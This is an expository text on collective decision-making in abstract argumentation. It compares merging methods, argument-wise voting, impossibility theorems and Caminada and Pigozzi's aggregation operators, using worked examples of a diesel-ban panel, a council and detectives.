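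One can build the orderings from the *Hamming distance*, which counts the arguments that belong to exactly one of two sets. A member's distance to a candidate set is the distance from her closest extension, and the group adds up its members' distances. On the diesel panel, {A, B, D, F} has the smallest total distance, seven. Voting on each argument gives the same set, which again includes both the ban and the artisans' objection to it.

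If the panel also rules out accepting both A and B, then {B, D, F}, which rejects the ban, ties at eight with {A, D, F}, which accepts it. No expert holds {A, D, F}, and no ranking produces it. It leaves out B without accepting C, the only argument that attacks B, so it can be an extension only if the reconstructed graph contains an attack that no expert reported.

### Why one graph may not be enough

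These methods can return several graphs. Delobelle and colleagues prove that no method that always returns a single graph can satisfy all their postulates under the grounded, complete, preferred or stable semantics.

Experts 1 and 2 show why. Expert 1 accepts {B, D, F} and Expert 2 accepts {A, B, D, F}. Suppose these two merge their views under a constraint that fixes everything they agree on, so that only the ban remains open. The result must contain at least one of the two sets, and fairness between the members then requires the other as well. But one preferred extension cannot contain another, and neither can one stable extension, so no single graph has both sets as extensions. A grounded extension is unique, which rules out having two of them. (For the complete semantics, the proof uses a different pair of sets.)

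The pair can return two graphs, one for each verdict. This represents their disagreement fairly, but it doesn't settle whether the city should ban diesel cars.

These methods have almost the opposite strengths to methods that merge attacks. They preserve unanimous extensions but can drop a unanimous attack. In the stadium debate, the group rejects the stadium, as every councillor does. But three graphs tie for closest to the councillors' own, and each keeps the attack from only one objection, so the official reason again depends on a tie-breaking rule.

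### When the disagreement comes from values

Like quota rules, these methods ignore values and can return a graph that fits no ranking.

The diesel panel shows this clearly. Under the sum, the closest graph is the majority graph, which fits a ranking and rejects the ban. It differs from the graphs of Experts 1 and 2 by one attack each and from Expert 3's by three. Leximax finds three graphs that differ from every expert's by exactly two attacks. Each makes one change to the majority graph:

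| Change to the majority graph | Verdict on the ban | Ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|
| F no longer defeats C | accepted | fairness, economy, environment, infrastructure |
| F no longer defeats G | rejected | none |
| G also defeats F | depends on the preferred extension | none |

The second graph lets the panel accept both that the city cannot afford extra costs (F) and that it should spend whatever health requires (G). In the third, F and G are deadlocked again. Both graphs are halfway between those of experts who rank the economy and the environment in opposite orders, but no strict ranking lies halfway between those orders.

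Coste-Marquis and colleagues left the merging of value-based frameworks for future work, but their provision for constraints suggests a remedy. If the members share a framework and its value labels, they can restrict the merge to graphs that some ranking of the values produces. Leximax then selects the first graph in the table and accepts the ban, while the sum still selects the majority graph and rejects it. On the vacant site, where the unrestricted sum returns a ring and approves nothing, the restricted sum returns a tie between the three councillors' own graphs, each of which approves building exactly one thing.

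The restriction makes sense only if the members' differences come from their rankings. Otherwise it would treat a misunderstanding or an overlooked attack as a difference in values.

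## Can the members simply vote on each argument?

Voting is simpler than merging whole graphs or whole sets of arguments, which takes complex methods and often ends in a tie. Every member labels each argument in, out or undecided, and the group gives each argument the label with the most votes. Rahwan and Tohmé introduced this *argument-wise plurality rule* in 2010, and Awad, Booth and colleagues studied it in detail in *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014). If two labels tie for first place on some argument, the rule gives no result.

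The opening example is a murder case with three arguments: the suspect is innocent, he was at the crime scene, and he was at a party. The crime-scene argument attacks the innocence argument, and the crime-scene and party arguments attack each other. One detective believes the suspect was at the party, and two believe he was at the crime scene. The result of the vote is the same as those two detectives' judgment, with the crime-scene argument in and the other two out.

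The rule fails for the vacant site. Each councillor accepts her own plan and rejects the other two, so the clinic, the park and the market hall each lose by two votes to one, and all three are labelled out. This is not a complete labelling, because the council has accepted nothing that attacks them, so it could not tell the clinic's supporters which plan beat theirs.

The same thing can happen when the options don't exclude one another. Awad and colleagues use a framework of five arguments that can be read as a harder murder case. The witness's statement and the doubt about it attack each other, and so do the fingerprints and the doubt about them. The statement and the fingerprints both attack the suspect's innocence.

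| | Detective 1 | Detective 2 | Detective 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A witness saw him there. | in | out | out | out |
| The witness is unreliable. | out | in | in | in |
| His fingerprints were there. | out | in | out | out |
| The fingerprints are old. | in | out | in | in |
| He is innocent. | out | out | in | out |

The team rejects his innocence, but it also rejects every piece of evidence against him. Awad and colleagues recognise this as a variant of the discursive dilemma.

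The council and the detectives each reject an argument without a reason. Reporting only the accepted arguments can hide this problem, because the council accepts the empty set and the detectives accept the two doubts, and both sets are admissible.

### What the rule gets right

As long as there are no ties, Awad and colleagues show that plurality voting is anonymous and has three further properties:

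- *Supportiveness*: the group never gives an argument a label that nobody voted for.
- *Monotonicity*: if members switch to the label that the group has already chosen, the group keeps it.
- *Strong systematicity*: the rule treats all arguments alike and all labels alike. If the votes on two arguments match, so do the results, and if everybody swaps one label for another, the result swaps in the same way.

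The rule is therefore unanimous and independent and has no dictator. It also satisfies *weak systematicity*, which requires equal treatment of arguments but not of labels.

A vote on the arguments would therefore have stopped the stadium that no councillor wanted.

Voting on each argument lacks two properties. *Universal domain* requires a result for every profile of complete labellings, and ties prevent that. Awad and colleagues regard this as a minor inconvenience. They are more worried about *collective rationality*, which here requires the group's labelling to be complete too. The detectives' vote violates this requirement.

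### List and Pettit's theorem

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments: An Impossibility Result*, that no rule for combining yes-or-no judgments can meet all four of their conditions, which *Collective argumentation* gives as universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and systematicity. The result holds if the *agenda*, the set of propositions under vote, contains two independent propositions, their conjunction, and the negations of all three.

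The breach-of-contract case is enough to prove the result for a group of three judges. A valid contract, a forbidden act and no liability each had two votes, so an anonymous and systematic rule must accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting them makes the court contradict itself, and so does rejecting them, because the court would then find no contract and no breach but still hold the defendant liable.

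Later work examined which agendas can lead majority voting into contradiction. Grossi and Pigozzi's textbook *Judgment Aggregation* organises the subject around how closely the propositions on an agenda are connected. Majority voting among an odd number of people is sure to avoid contradiction exactly when every contradictory set of propositions on the agenda includes two that contradict each other. For two such propositions both to pass, someone would have to accept both, because any two majorities share a member. The judges' contradiction takes three propositions, any two of which are compatible.

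If we replace systematicity with independence, the court can keep its answers consistent by answering yes to each of the three questions only when all the judges do, and no otherwise. This works because if every judge finds a contract and a breach, every judge also finds the defendant liable. But a single judge can block liability.

This escape is not available on more closely connected agendas. Suppose a chain of conditional inferences links any proposition to any other, and the agenda meets one further technical condition. Dietrich and List, and independently Dokow and Holzman, showed that the only unanimous and independent rules with universal domain and collective rationality are then dictatorships. Rankings of three or more values form such an agenda, and Arrow's theorem is a special case of this result. Allowing the group to leave some propositions open doesn't help much, because the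 possible rules are then *oligarchies*, in which the unanimous judgments of a fixed set of members become the group's. If that set includes every member, the rule is fair but seldom decides anything.

### Four theorems about labellings

Unlike propositions, arguments have a third label, "undecided", but allowing a group to use it still leaves limits on how the group can combine its members' judgments. Awad and colleagues prove four theorems, each showing that, for some argumentation frameworks, no rule has all the properties in that theorem's row.

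| Number of members | Properties that no rule can combine |
|---|---|
| divisible by three | universal domain, anonymity, strong systematicity |
| even | universal domain, anonymity, strong systematicity, collective rationality |
| even | universal domain, anonymity, weak systematicity, collective rationality, unanimity |
| divisible by three | universal domain apart from ties, anonymity, weak systematicity, collective rationality, supportiveness |

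The proof of the first result uses a three-way tie, in which a third of the members label an argument in, a third out, and a third undecided. Now suppose those who said in switch to out, those who said out to undecided, and those who said undecided to in. By strong systematicity, the group's label must change in the same way. But each label has as many votes as before, so by anonymity the group's label must stay the same.

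The second theorem requires an argument that can be labelled *out* or *undecided* but never *in*. Suppose half the members label it *out* and half label it *undecided*, and then every member switches to the other label. Only the label *in* would be unaffected by the switch, and collective rationality forbids that label for this argument.

Both proofs depend on treating the three labels alike, which is a strong requirement if "undecided" is a halfway position between in and out. Awad and colleagues therefore consider a modified plurality rule that resolves every tie as undecided. It satisfies universal domain, anonymity and weak systematicity, but it still fails on the detectives' case, which has no ties.

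For the third theorem, take two arguments *a* and *b* that attack each other and also attack *c*. Half the members accept *a*, the other half accept *b*, and everybody rejects *c*. Then *a* and *b* get the same label by anonymity and weak systematicity, and *c* is out by unanimity. Unanimity only covers members who submit identical labellings, but weak systematicity includes independence, which extends it to single arguments. *c* can only be legally out if *a* or *b* is in, and since they have the same label, both are in, although they attack each other.

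The fourth theorem does not depend on ties. Awad and colleagues prove it with the five-argument framework, but the vacant site example gives a shorter proof. Each plan has one vote for in and two for out, so an anonymous and weakly systematic rule gives all three the same label. They cannot all be in because they attack one another, and they cannot all be out because then nothing would defeat them. They could legally all be undecided, but nobody voted for that label.

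Having five members, a number that none of the four theorems covers, would not help this council either. If two want the clinic, two want the park and one wants the market, the clinic and the park must get the same label. They can't both be in, and they can't be undecided because no one voted for that, so both are out. That is legal only if the market is in, so the rule must accept an option with a single vote. But then, when three members want the clinic, one the park and one the market, the rule accepts both the park and the market, since each has one vote.

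### What giving up each condition costs

*Universal domain* ensures that the group never has to reject a member's verdict. Without it, voting is limited to groups whose verdicts happen to be compatible. *Collective argumentation* reports three restrictions from Bodanza under which plurality voting works: the number of members is odd, the framework has only three complete labellings, and members leave as little undecided as possible. One of the three labellings is always the grounded one, which members rule out because it leaves the most undecided. They therefore choose between at most two labellings, and the one with a majority wins on every argument.

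Even universal domain may cover too little in practice, because it only concerns complete labellings. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) argues that such strict standards are unrealistic online, where people often vote before they have seen all the arguments. Awad and colleagues have in mind a jury, which votes after the lawyers on both sides have finished.

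*Collective rationality* ensures that the group has a reason for every label. A team of detectives needs those reasons because the prosecutor would otherwise have a suspect but no evidence, while a newspaper polling its readers can do without them.

*Independence* makes the procedure easy to run and check, because only the votes on an argument determine its label. But attacks make arguments depend on one another, and Awad and colleagues call the condition questionable in this setting. They keep it partly because it matters in other research on strategic voting, though they note that nobody had yet established that connection for labellings. If the detectives dropped *Independence*, they could vote on the evidence alone and work out the other labels from the result. They would then reject both pieces of evidence and find the suspect innocent, against the opinion of two of the three detectives.

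*Anonymity* gives everybody an equal say. A casting vote would give the chair more say than the others, but using it to settle an even split between *a* and *b* seems harmless. In the vacant site case she would need more than a casting vote, because her plan would have to win with two councillors against it.

*Unanimity* and *supportiveness* tie the result to the votes. If neither were required, the council could always declare all three plans undecided, even when every member wants a clinic. That would still be legal and treat everybody equally. Dropping only supportiveness is less drastic. Awad and colleagues think "undecided" might be a reasonable compromise when half the members say in and half say out, and they define a weaker version that requires support only for the other two labels. But their third theorem doesn't use supportiveness, so it still applies to groups of even size.

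*Systematicity* keeps the rule from favouring some arguments over others. Courts do favour some when they place a burden of proof, so this condition may seem the easiest to give up. In the harder murder case, suppose no detective leaves any argument undecided. The team could accept a piece of evidence if at least one detective does, and every other argument only if all of them do. The result is always legal, because a detective who rejects the suspect's innocence accepts some evidence against him, and so the team accepts it too. The rule is also anonymous, independent and unanimous. But it puts the burden of proof on the suspect, because the team rejects his innocence if even one detective does.

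### Where plurality voting fails and where it is safe

To locate the failures, Awad and colleagues divide collective rationality into smaller requirements, one or two for each label. An accepted argument must have no accepted attacker and no undecided attacker. A rejected argument must have at least one accepted attacker. An undecided argument must have no accepted attacker and at least one undecided attacker.

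They then ask whether it helps if members submit only certain kinds of complete labelling. A *stable* labelling leaves nothing undecided, and a *semi-stable* one leaves as little undecided as possible.

| Labellings submitted | In: no attacker in | In: no attacker undecided | Out: an attacker in | Undecided: no attacker in | Undecided: an attacker undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grounded | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
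| stable | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| semi-stable, preferred or any complete | yes | no | no | no | no |

The grounded row is less encouraging than it looks. A framework has only one grounded labelling, so everybody submits the same thing.

The first column shows the main result, which is that the group never accepts two arguments when one attacks the other. Counting votes proves this. Suppose *b* attacks *a* and the group accepts *a*. Then more members accept *a* than reject it. Every member who accepts one of the two arguments rejects the other, so more members reject *b* than accept it, and the group cannot accept *b*.

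The second column fails when many members are undecided. For example, seven detectives might disagree about the harder murder case. Three think the suspect is innocent. Two reject his innocence because of the witness and are undecided about the fingerprints, and the other two are undecided about everything. Innocence wins with three votes, against two to reject it and two undecided. But four of the seven are undecided about the fingerprints, so the team declares him innocent while undecided about that evidence.

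In *Aggregating Alternative Extensions of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Chen and Endriss found much the same pattern for quota rules, which accept an argument if enough members do. Any quota above half keeps the accepted set conflict-free. A quota of one ensures that every accepted argument has its defenders, since any member who accepts an argument also accepts its defenders. No quota does both in every framework. For instance, a proposal may face one objection that has two replies. If some members accept the proposal with the first reply and others accept it with the second, the proposal can reach a quota that neither reply reaches. The group then accepts a proposal that it cannot defend. This cannot happen with a majority quota if no objection has more than one reply.

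For plurality voting, Awad and colleagues also find two kinds of framework that guarantee a complete labelling whenever there are no ties. In one, each argument has at most one attacker that could ever be undecided. An argument with a single attacker always gets a label consistent with its attacker's, because the attacker's label determines it.

The other kind depends on what they call *issues*. Two arguments belong to the same issue if, in every complete labelling, they have the same label, or if, in every complete labelling, each is in exactly when the other is out. If every connected part of the framework is a single issue, a vote on any argument is also a vote on all the arguments connected to it. The simple murder case has this form. The harder one has three issues: the witness, the fingerprints and the suspect's innocence. Awad and colleagues observe that removing one attack would make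 it safe, for example if the fingerprints no longer counted against his innocence.

### Each audience labels its own graph

When the three experts voted on the diesel debate, the panel accepted both the ban (A) and the artisans' objection to it (B), even though the debate should be safe by this test. Its eight attacks allow only three complete labellings. One accepts A, C, E and G and rejects the rest, another accepts B, D and F and rejects the rest, and the third leaves everything undecided. All seven arguments therefore form a single issue.

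The theorem is correct, but it assumes that everybody labels the same graph, and Expert 2 labels her own, in which B does not defeat A. Awad and colleagues note this difference when they compare their work with research on merging attacks. If members disagree about an attack, one may accept both arguments while another accepts only the attacker. This is routine for audiences but impossible in Awad and colleagues' setting.

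They do not pursue the case of audiences, so the following points are analysis from the definitions, not published results. First, the assumption of a common graph does not carry over directly to audiences. Without same-value cycles, a defeat graph has exactly one complete labelling, so members who shared a defeat graph would have nothing to vote about.

An audience's verdict is illegal on the shared graph only when she accepts two arguments and ignores an attack between them, as Expert 2 does. Her rejections are always legal, because she rejects an argument only if something she accepts defeats it, and every defeat is also an attack in the shared graph. The 24 rankings of the four values lead to eight different verdicts on the diesel debate. Only two of these verdicts are legal on the shared graph, and eight of the 24 rankings lead to one of the other six.

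This cannot happen in a framework where every attack goes both ways, because at least one direction always succeeds. The vacant site is such a framework, and its councillors' verdicts are all legal on the shared graph, so the impossibility proof that uses them also holds for audiences. The proof with *a*, *b* and *c* carries over too, because the two halves of the group could both rank *c*'s value last and disagree about the other two. The proofs of the two theorems that require strong systematicity do not carry over, because they need undecided votes, which strict audiences never cast.

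The guarantees fare worse. Consider a second diesel panel, whose members all put the environment last:

| Ranking | Accepted |
|---|---|
| fairness, economy, infrastructure, environment | C, D, F |
| infrastructure, economy, fairness, environment | B, E, F |
| fairness, infrastructure, economy, environment | A, C, E, F |
| Vote | C, E, F |

This panel accepts the subsidy for artisans (C) and the new charging stations (E) and rejects both objections to the ban (B and D), but it still rejects the ban by two votes to one. The first expert opposes the ban because of the charging stations and the second because of the artisans, just as two detectives doubted the suspect's innocence for different reasons. The framework is the same single issue as before, so a group that labelled the shared graph could never reach this result.

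### What counts as a coherent verdict?

An audience can be coherent and still break the rules of the shared graph, so a group of audiences has to decide what conditions its verdict should meet. There are at least three candidates. The group could require the verdict to be legal on the shared attack graph, as Awad and colleagues do. It could require that some strict ranking of the values produces the verdict, a test that Lisowski and colleagues apply to graphs. Or it could require that at least one member holds the verdict. The table shows whether verdicts from the diesel panels and the vacant site meet each condition.

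| Verdict | Legal on the shared graph | Some ranking produces it | Some member holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diesel panel accepts A, B, D and F (its vote) | no | yes | yes |
| First diesel panel accepts B, D and F | yes | yes | yes |
| First diesel panel accepts A, C, D and F | no | yes | no |
| Second diesel panel accepts C, E and F (its vote) | no | no | no |
| Council rejects all three plans (its vote) | no | no | no |
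| Council leaves all three plans undecided | yes | no | no |
| Council accepts only the clinic | yes | yes | yes |

Legality on the shared graph is the wrong test for audiences. If all three experts had Expert 2's ranking, they would agree on every argument, but the test would still require the panel to overrule them because B attacks A. It would be odd to let each member set aside an attack because of her values but forbid a unanimous group to do so. Leaving all three plans undecided also passes the test, even though the values were supposed to break that deadlock.

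A representative-voter rule can always meet the requirement that some member hold the verdict. But this requirement excludes any compromise verdict that no member already holds. On the first diesel panel, the ordering fairness, economy, environment, infrastructure is a reasonable compromise between Experts 2 and 3. It leads to the verdict A, C, D and F (a ban with a subsidy for artisans), which no expert holds.

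The remaining requirement, that some ranking of the values produce the verdict, seems the best fit for a value-based group. It allows exactly the verdicts that a single coherent person could reach, and with four values one can check it by trying all 24 rankings. It is still a modest standard, because the first panel's vote meets it even though two of the three experts reject every ranking that produces that verdict.

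Expert 2 is right under the changed standard, but voting on each argument still fails. On the vacant site, an anonymous rule that treats the plans alike must give all three the same label, and no ranking does that, whether the label is in, out or undecided. The impossibility holds here even without supportiveness. If the council wants to build exactly one thing, it has to favour one plan or one councillor when the votes are tied, for instance with a tie-breaking order.

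## Is there a group verdict that no member has to contradict?

A coherent verdict can still require a member to defend judgments she believes are wrong. If the diesel panel adopts the result of its vote on the arguments, {A, B, D, F}, Expert 3 has to present six such judgments to the public. In *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation* (2011), Caminada and Pigozzi look for verdicts that every member can defend without arguing against her own beliefs.

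Losing a vote gives Expert 3 little reason to revise her ranking of values. Caminada and Pigozzi use a distinction from Philip Pettit to explain why a member need not always defer to the majority. A witness who remembers a black getaway car may reasonably give in if several equally reliable witnesses remember a blue one. She has less reason to give up her opinion on the death penalty when others disagree, because it is tied to many of her other beliefs. A ranking of values is more like the opinion on the death penalty.

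### When does a verdict contradict a member?

Caminada and Pigozzi compare the group's labelling with each member's in two ways:

- A labelling L₁ is *less or equally committed* than L₂, written L₁ ⊑ L₂, if every argument that is in under L₁ is also in under L₂, and every argument that is out under L₁ is also out under L₂.
- L₁ and L₂ are *compatible*, written L₁ ≈ L₂, if no argument is in under one and out under the other.

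If the group's labelling is less committed than a member's, or equally committed, she agrees with everything the group has decided. If it is only compatible with hers, the group may also have decided questions that she left open.

The group also needs reasons for its verdict, so Caminada and Pigozzi require at least an *admissible* labelling, which differs from a complete labelling only in that undecided labels need no justification.

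### Three ways to run the meeting

The *sceptical operator* first labels each argument *in* if every member accepts it, *out* if every member rejects it, and *undecided* otherwise. It then changes any label without a reason to *undecided*, such as the *out* label of an argument with no accepted attacker. Each change can remove the reason for another label, so the operator repeats the check until every remaining *in* and *out* label has a reason. The result is called the *down-admissible* labelling of the initial one.

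The order in which the chair changes labels to undecided does not affect the result. Changing other labels to undecided never supplies a missing reason, so every unjustified label must eventually be changed too. The chair always ends up with the most committed admissible labelling that is less or equally committed than every member's.

Under the *credulous operator*, the chair first labels an argument "in" if at least one member accepts it and nobody rejects it, and "out" if at least one member rejects it and nobody accepts it. She then removes unjustified labels as before.

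The *super-credulous operator* adds a third phase, in which the chair labels undecided arguments whose label follows from what the group has already decided. An undecided argument becomes in if all its attackers are out, and out if any attacker is in. She repeats this until no more labels change. The result is the *up-complete* labelling, the least committed complete labelling that keeps everything decided so far.

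The three operators can give three different results. Suppose two new detectives review the harder murder case, in which the witness's statement and the fingerprints both attack the suspect's innocence. Detective 4 has dismissed the statement, Detective 5 has dismissed the fingerprints, and neither has a view on the evidence the other dismissed.

| | Detective 4 | Detective 5 | Sceptical | Credulous | Super-credulous |
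|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A witness saw him there. | out | undecided | undecided | out | out |
| The witness is unreliable. | in | undecided | undecided | in | in |
| His fingerprints were there. | undecided | out | undecided | out | out |
| The fingerprints are old. | undecided | in | undecided | in | in |
| He is innocent. | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | in |

The sceptical operator leaves every argument undecided because the detectives share no firm opinion. The credulous operator combines their opinions and rejects both pieces of evidence, but it leaves the suspect's innocence undecided even though all its attackers are now rejected. Its result is admissible but therefore not complete. The super-credulous operator accepts the suspect's innocence, which neither detective had declared but neither has grounds to object to.

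The third phase never contradicts a member whose own labelling is admissible. When the chair accepts an argument, the group has rejected all its attackers, so no member accepts any of them. Such a member rejects an argument only if she accepts one of its attackers, so she doesn't reject this one. The same reasoning applies when the chair rejects an argument.

A group could decide even more without contradicting anyone, but it would soon be guessing. Suppose one detective trusts the witness, the other doesn't, and both are undecided about the fingerprints. The team could accept or dismiss the fingerprints, and either verdict would be compatible with both detectives' views, but nothing in those views favours one over the other. Caminada and Pigozzi therefore think a group probably can't reasonably decide more than the super-credulous operator allows.

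### Agreeing for different reasons

All three operators can lose a unanimous judgment. An example is the original team without Detective 3. Detective 1 believes only the witness and Detective 2 believes only the fingerprints, so both reject the suspect's innocence. If we add the argument that the police should charge him, which his innocence attacks, both detectives accept the new argument.

The chair starts with the suspect's innocence out, the charge in and all the evidence undecided. But the team has accepted no evidence against his innocence, so innocence becomes undecided. Innocence attacks the charge and is no longer out, so the charge becomes undecided too. The team reaches no verdict on anything, although both detectives want to charge the suspect.

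Logicians call a conclusion like this one, which everyone reaches through a different argument, a *floating conclusion*. Caminada and Pigozzi cite the philosopher John Horty, who considers such conclusions less secure than those based on a common argument. They also cite the economist Klaus Nehring, who thinks a group should respect unanimity when its members share a self-interest in the outcome, but may override it when they share responsibility for the decision, as judges do. This fits the detectives' case well, because each thinks the other's evidence is worthless, and a prosecutor would want to know that before going to court.

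The example also shows that the operators give up independence. If both detectives believed the witness, the votes on the suspect's innocence would stay the same, but the team would reject that claim. In exchange, the operators accept every profile of admissible labellings, always return an admissible labelling, and treat all members alike. If all members submit the same complete labelling, the operators return that labelling.

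A group that insists on independence can stop after the first phase of the sceptical operator. Caminada and Pigozzi show that this shorter procedure meets the standard conditions if the group requires only that no accepted argument attacks another. Under this procedure, the detectives would charge the suspect but be unable to give a reason for the charge.

### What caution costs

On the diesel panel, Experts 1 and 3 disagree about all seven arguments, so the sceptical operator leaves all seven undecided. The credulous operator does too, because each argument has one expert for it and another against it. The third phase then has no decided arguments to start from, so the third operator also gives the city no verdict on whether to ban diesel cars.

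Expert 2's opinion doesn't change the result, and neither would the opinions of a hundred more experts who agreed with it. Each operator's result depends only on which labellings the members hold, not on how many members hold each one. A single member can therefore block any judgment she disagrees with, and under the sceptical operator she can do so just by being undecided.

Some members' attendance may make no difference to the group's verdict. Caminada and Pigozzi imagine a faculty meeting at which Gabriella shares all of Martin's opinions and has some others. Under the sceptical operator, her attendance changes nothing, because the group can't adopt an opinion that Martin doesn't hold. Martin's attendance is redundant instead if the group uses one of the credulous operators.

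Caminada and Pigozzi show that a large and varied group can still reach firm judgments. If the members between them hold every complete labelling of the framework, the sceptical operator returns the grounded labelling. The other two operators return the *ideal* labelling, which is the most committed admissible labelling that is less or equally committed than every preferred one. Both results depend only on the framework, so they could be computed without consulting the members.

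### The operators and value-based audiences

Audiences with strict rankings pose two further problems, which follow from the definitions but which Caminada and Pigozzi do not discuss. (As before, no cycle of attacks runs among arguments that promote the same value.)

Such an audience never leaves an argument undecided, so the credulous operator has no undecided members to count as consenting. If members disagree about an argument, at least one accepts it and at least one rejects it. The first phases of the sceptical and credulous operators therefore produce the same list. If the group contains every possible ranking, the only arguments accepted on that list are the objectively acceptable ones.

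The other, more serious problem is that the chair looks for reasons in the shared framework, where Expert 2's verdict is illegal because it includes both the ban and an argument that attacks it. Suppose all three experts had Expert 2's ranking. The chair would first record their common verdict, {A, B, D, F}, then change the ban to undecided because it has accepted attackers, and reject it in the third phase. The super-credulous panel would therefore reject a ban that every member supports. The proof that no member has to contradict herself assumes that each member's labelling is admissible on the shared framework, and Expert 2's is not.

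A natural fix is to check the reasons against every member's defeat graph instead. The group then accepts an argument only if it has rejected everything that defeats the argument for any member. It rejects an argument only if, for each member, it has accepted something that defeats the argument. The chair can still make the changes in any order, by the same reasoning as before. Three experts who all had Expert 2's ranking would keep their verdict, and each member could explain every part of any group verdict by her own values.

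The stadium debate is the best example of this. Merging the councillors' rankings or defeat graphs led to a verdict in favour of a stadium that none of them wanted. The sceptical operator rejects the stadium, with or without the repair, and each councillor can give her own reason for rejecting it.

The repair does not help the original diesel panel, since Experts 1 and 3 still agree on nothing.

### Between unanimity and majority

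*Interval Methods for Judgment Aggregation in Argumentation* (Booth, Awad and Rahwan, 2014) places the first phases of these operators in a larger family of rules that also contains majority voting. An *interval method* decides each argument by comparing the votes for in with the votes for out. If one label gets *l* votes and the other gets fewer, *k*, the first becomes the group's label when the pair (*k*, *l*) is on a list of sufficiently clear victories that the group has fixed in advance. If the pair isn't on the list, or the votes tie, the argument is undecided. The list must include (0, *n*), a unanimous vote of the *n* members.

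Five choices of the list give familiar rules:

- *Sceptical*: only (0, *n*) counts.
- *Credulous*: any victory without opposition counts, so *k* = 0.
- *Majority*: the winner needs more than half of all members.
- *Plurality*: the winner also needs more votes than undecided has.
- *In/out winner*: any lead over the opposite label is enough.

The table applies them to a group of seven.

| Votes for in, out and undecided | Sceptical | Credulous | Majority | Plurality | In/out winner |
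|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 0, 0 | in | in | in | in | in |
| 1, 0, 6 | undecided | in | undecided | undecided | in |
| 2, 1, 4 | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | in |
| 3, 2, 2 | undecided | undecided | undecided | in | in |
| 4, 3, 0 | undecided | undecided | in | in | in |

A longer list of victories always gives an equally or more committed result, so the sceptical rule is the most cautious in the family and the in/out winner is the boldest. The credulous and majority rules are not ordered in this way, because one vote can be enough for the credulous rule while four out of seven can be too few for it.

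The choice is simpler for strict audiences, because there are no undecided votes and *k* is always *n* − *l*. If a larger majority suffices whenever a smaller one does, the group only has to choose a threshold between a bare majority and unanimity. A panel of nine could require seven votes, for instance, so that one or two dissenters could not block a judgment, but up to two members might then have to defend a judgment they reject.

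Booth and colleagues characterise interval methods by six conditions. Besides anonymity and unanimity, they require that:

- Two arguments that only attack each other always get a complete labelling.
- The names of the arguments make no difference.
- A label never wins if its opposite has more votes.
- The group's label for an argument depends only on the votes on that argument, even if other arguments enter or leave the debate.

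The last of these is a strong form of independence. It means one can work out how a rule treats any argument by imagining a debate between that argument and a single rival, which is why such a short list of victories can describe the whole rule.

Interval methods usually fail to return a complete labelling, as majority voting did for the detectives. Booth and colleagues repair the result with Caminada and Pigozzi's last two phases, first removing unjustified labels and then adding those that follow. The repaired methods lose independence but keep a weaker property called *directionality*, which means that an argument's label depends only on the votes on that argument and on any argument with a chain of attacks leading to it. This seems a reasonable trade-off, since an argument's attackers, and their attackers in turn, are what should affect its label.

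But the repair can overrule a majority. The three original detectives reject both pieces of evidence and, by two votes to one, the suspect's innocence. No accepted argument attacks his innocence, so the chair first changes its label to undecided. Since all its attackers are out, she then changes it to in, the same result as a vote on the evidence alone. The repaired majority rule also rejects the diesel ban.

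Booth returned to the subject in a talk printed in the *Arg-LPNMR 2016 Proceedings* (Gaggl, Nieves and Strass, 2016). According to his summary, a repaired method is guaranteed never to choose a label over a more popular opposite only if it never lets a label win against any opposition. The interval methods that meet this condition are also the only ones compatible with every member. A group that wants to avoid both contradicting a member and choosing a label over a more popular opposite must therefore let a single opponent block a label.

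He also describes a method that uses the votes to settle attacks, much as a ranking of values does. If two arguments attack each other and only one has enough support, the group deletes the other's attack, then takes the grounded labelling of what remains. On the diesel panel, F (there is no money) has two votes and G (health matters more) has one, so under a majority threshold, the panel deletes G's attack on F. It then accepts B, D and F and again rejects the ban.

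### Would the members prefer another verdict?

Even when a verdict contradicts no member, every member may prefer another verdict. Awad, Caminada and colleagues (2016), in *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)*, examine when this can happen and whether members gain by misreporting their views. A verdict is *Pareto optimal* within a set of verdicts if no other verdict in the set is at least as good for every member and better for at least one.

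They assume that each member likes her own labelling best and prefers other labellings the closer they are to hers. Closeness can mean several things, and three choices lead to eight kinds of preference:

- A member may count her disagreements with a verdict, or she may call one verdict closer than another only if it removes some disagreements without adding new ones.
- She may look at single arguments or at issues, which are groups of arguments whose labels always change together.
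- She may regard undecided as just as far from in as out is, or as halfway between them.

The sceptical operator is Pareto optimal for all eight kinds of preference. The credulous and super-credulous operators are Pareto optimal only if members do not count disagreements. Awad and colleagues conclude that the sceptical operator is better in this respect.

But the operators' verdicts are not compared with the same alternatives. Awad and colleagues compare the sceptical verdict only with admissible labellings that are also at most as committed as every member's. Each of the others comes from changing more of the sceptical verdict's labels to undecided, which moves it further from every member, so the sceptical verdict can hardly fail to be the closest. They compare the credulous verdict with every admissible labelling that is compatible with the members' views, and the super-credulous verdict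 with every complete one.

The operators can be compared on a small example. Three detectives examine three pieces of evidence. Each piece is paired with a doubt about it, and the two attack each other, so there are six arguments. In both cases below, the credulous operators reject all three pieces, and the sceptical operator leaves all six arguments undecided.

| What the detectives think | Sceptical verdict differs from each detective's on | Credulous verdict differs from each detective's on |
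|---|---|---|
| Each has dismissed a different piece and is undecided about the other two. | 2 arguments | 4 arguments |
| Each is undecided about a different piece and has dismissed the other two. | 4 arguments | 2 arguments |

If the detectives count disagreements, they all prefer the sceptical verdict in the first case and the credulous verdict in the second. Cautious groups do better with the sceptical operator, and groups whose members have many firm and compatible opinions do better with the credulous one.

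On the diesel panel, leaving everything undecided is the only verdict compatible with both Expert 1 and Expert 3, so it is Pareto optimal among compatible verdicts simply because there are no others. If incompatible verdicts are also allowed, the result depends on how bad the experts consider an undecided label compared with a wrong one. The undecided verdict differs from each expert's on all seven arguments, while Expert 2's verdict differs from Expert 1's on one and from Expert 3's on six. If an undecided label is as bad as a wrong one, all three experts prefer Expert 2's verdict to the undecided one. If it is only half as bad, Expert 3 prefers the undecided verdict.

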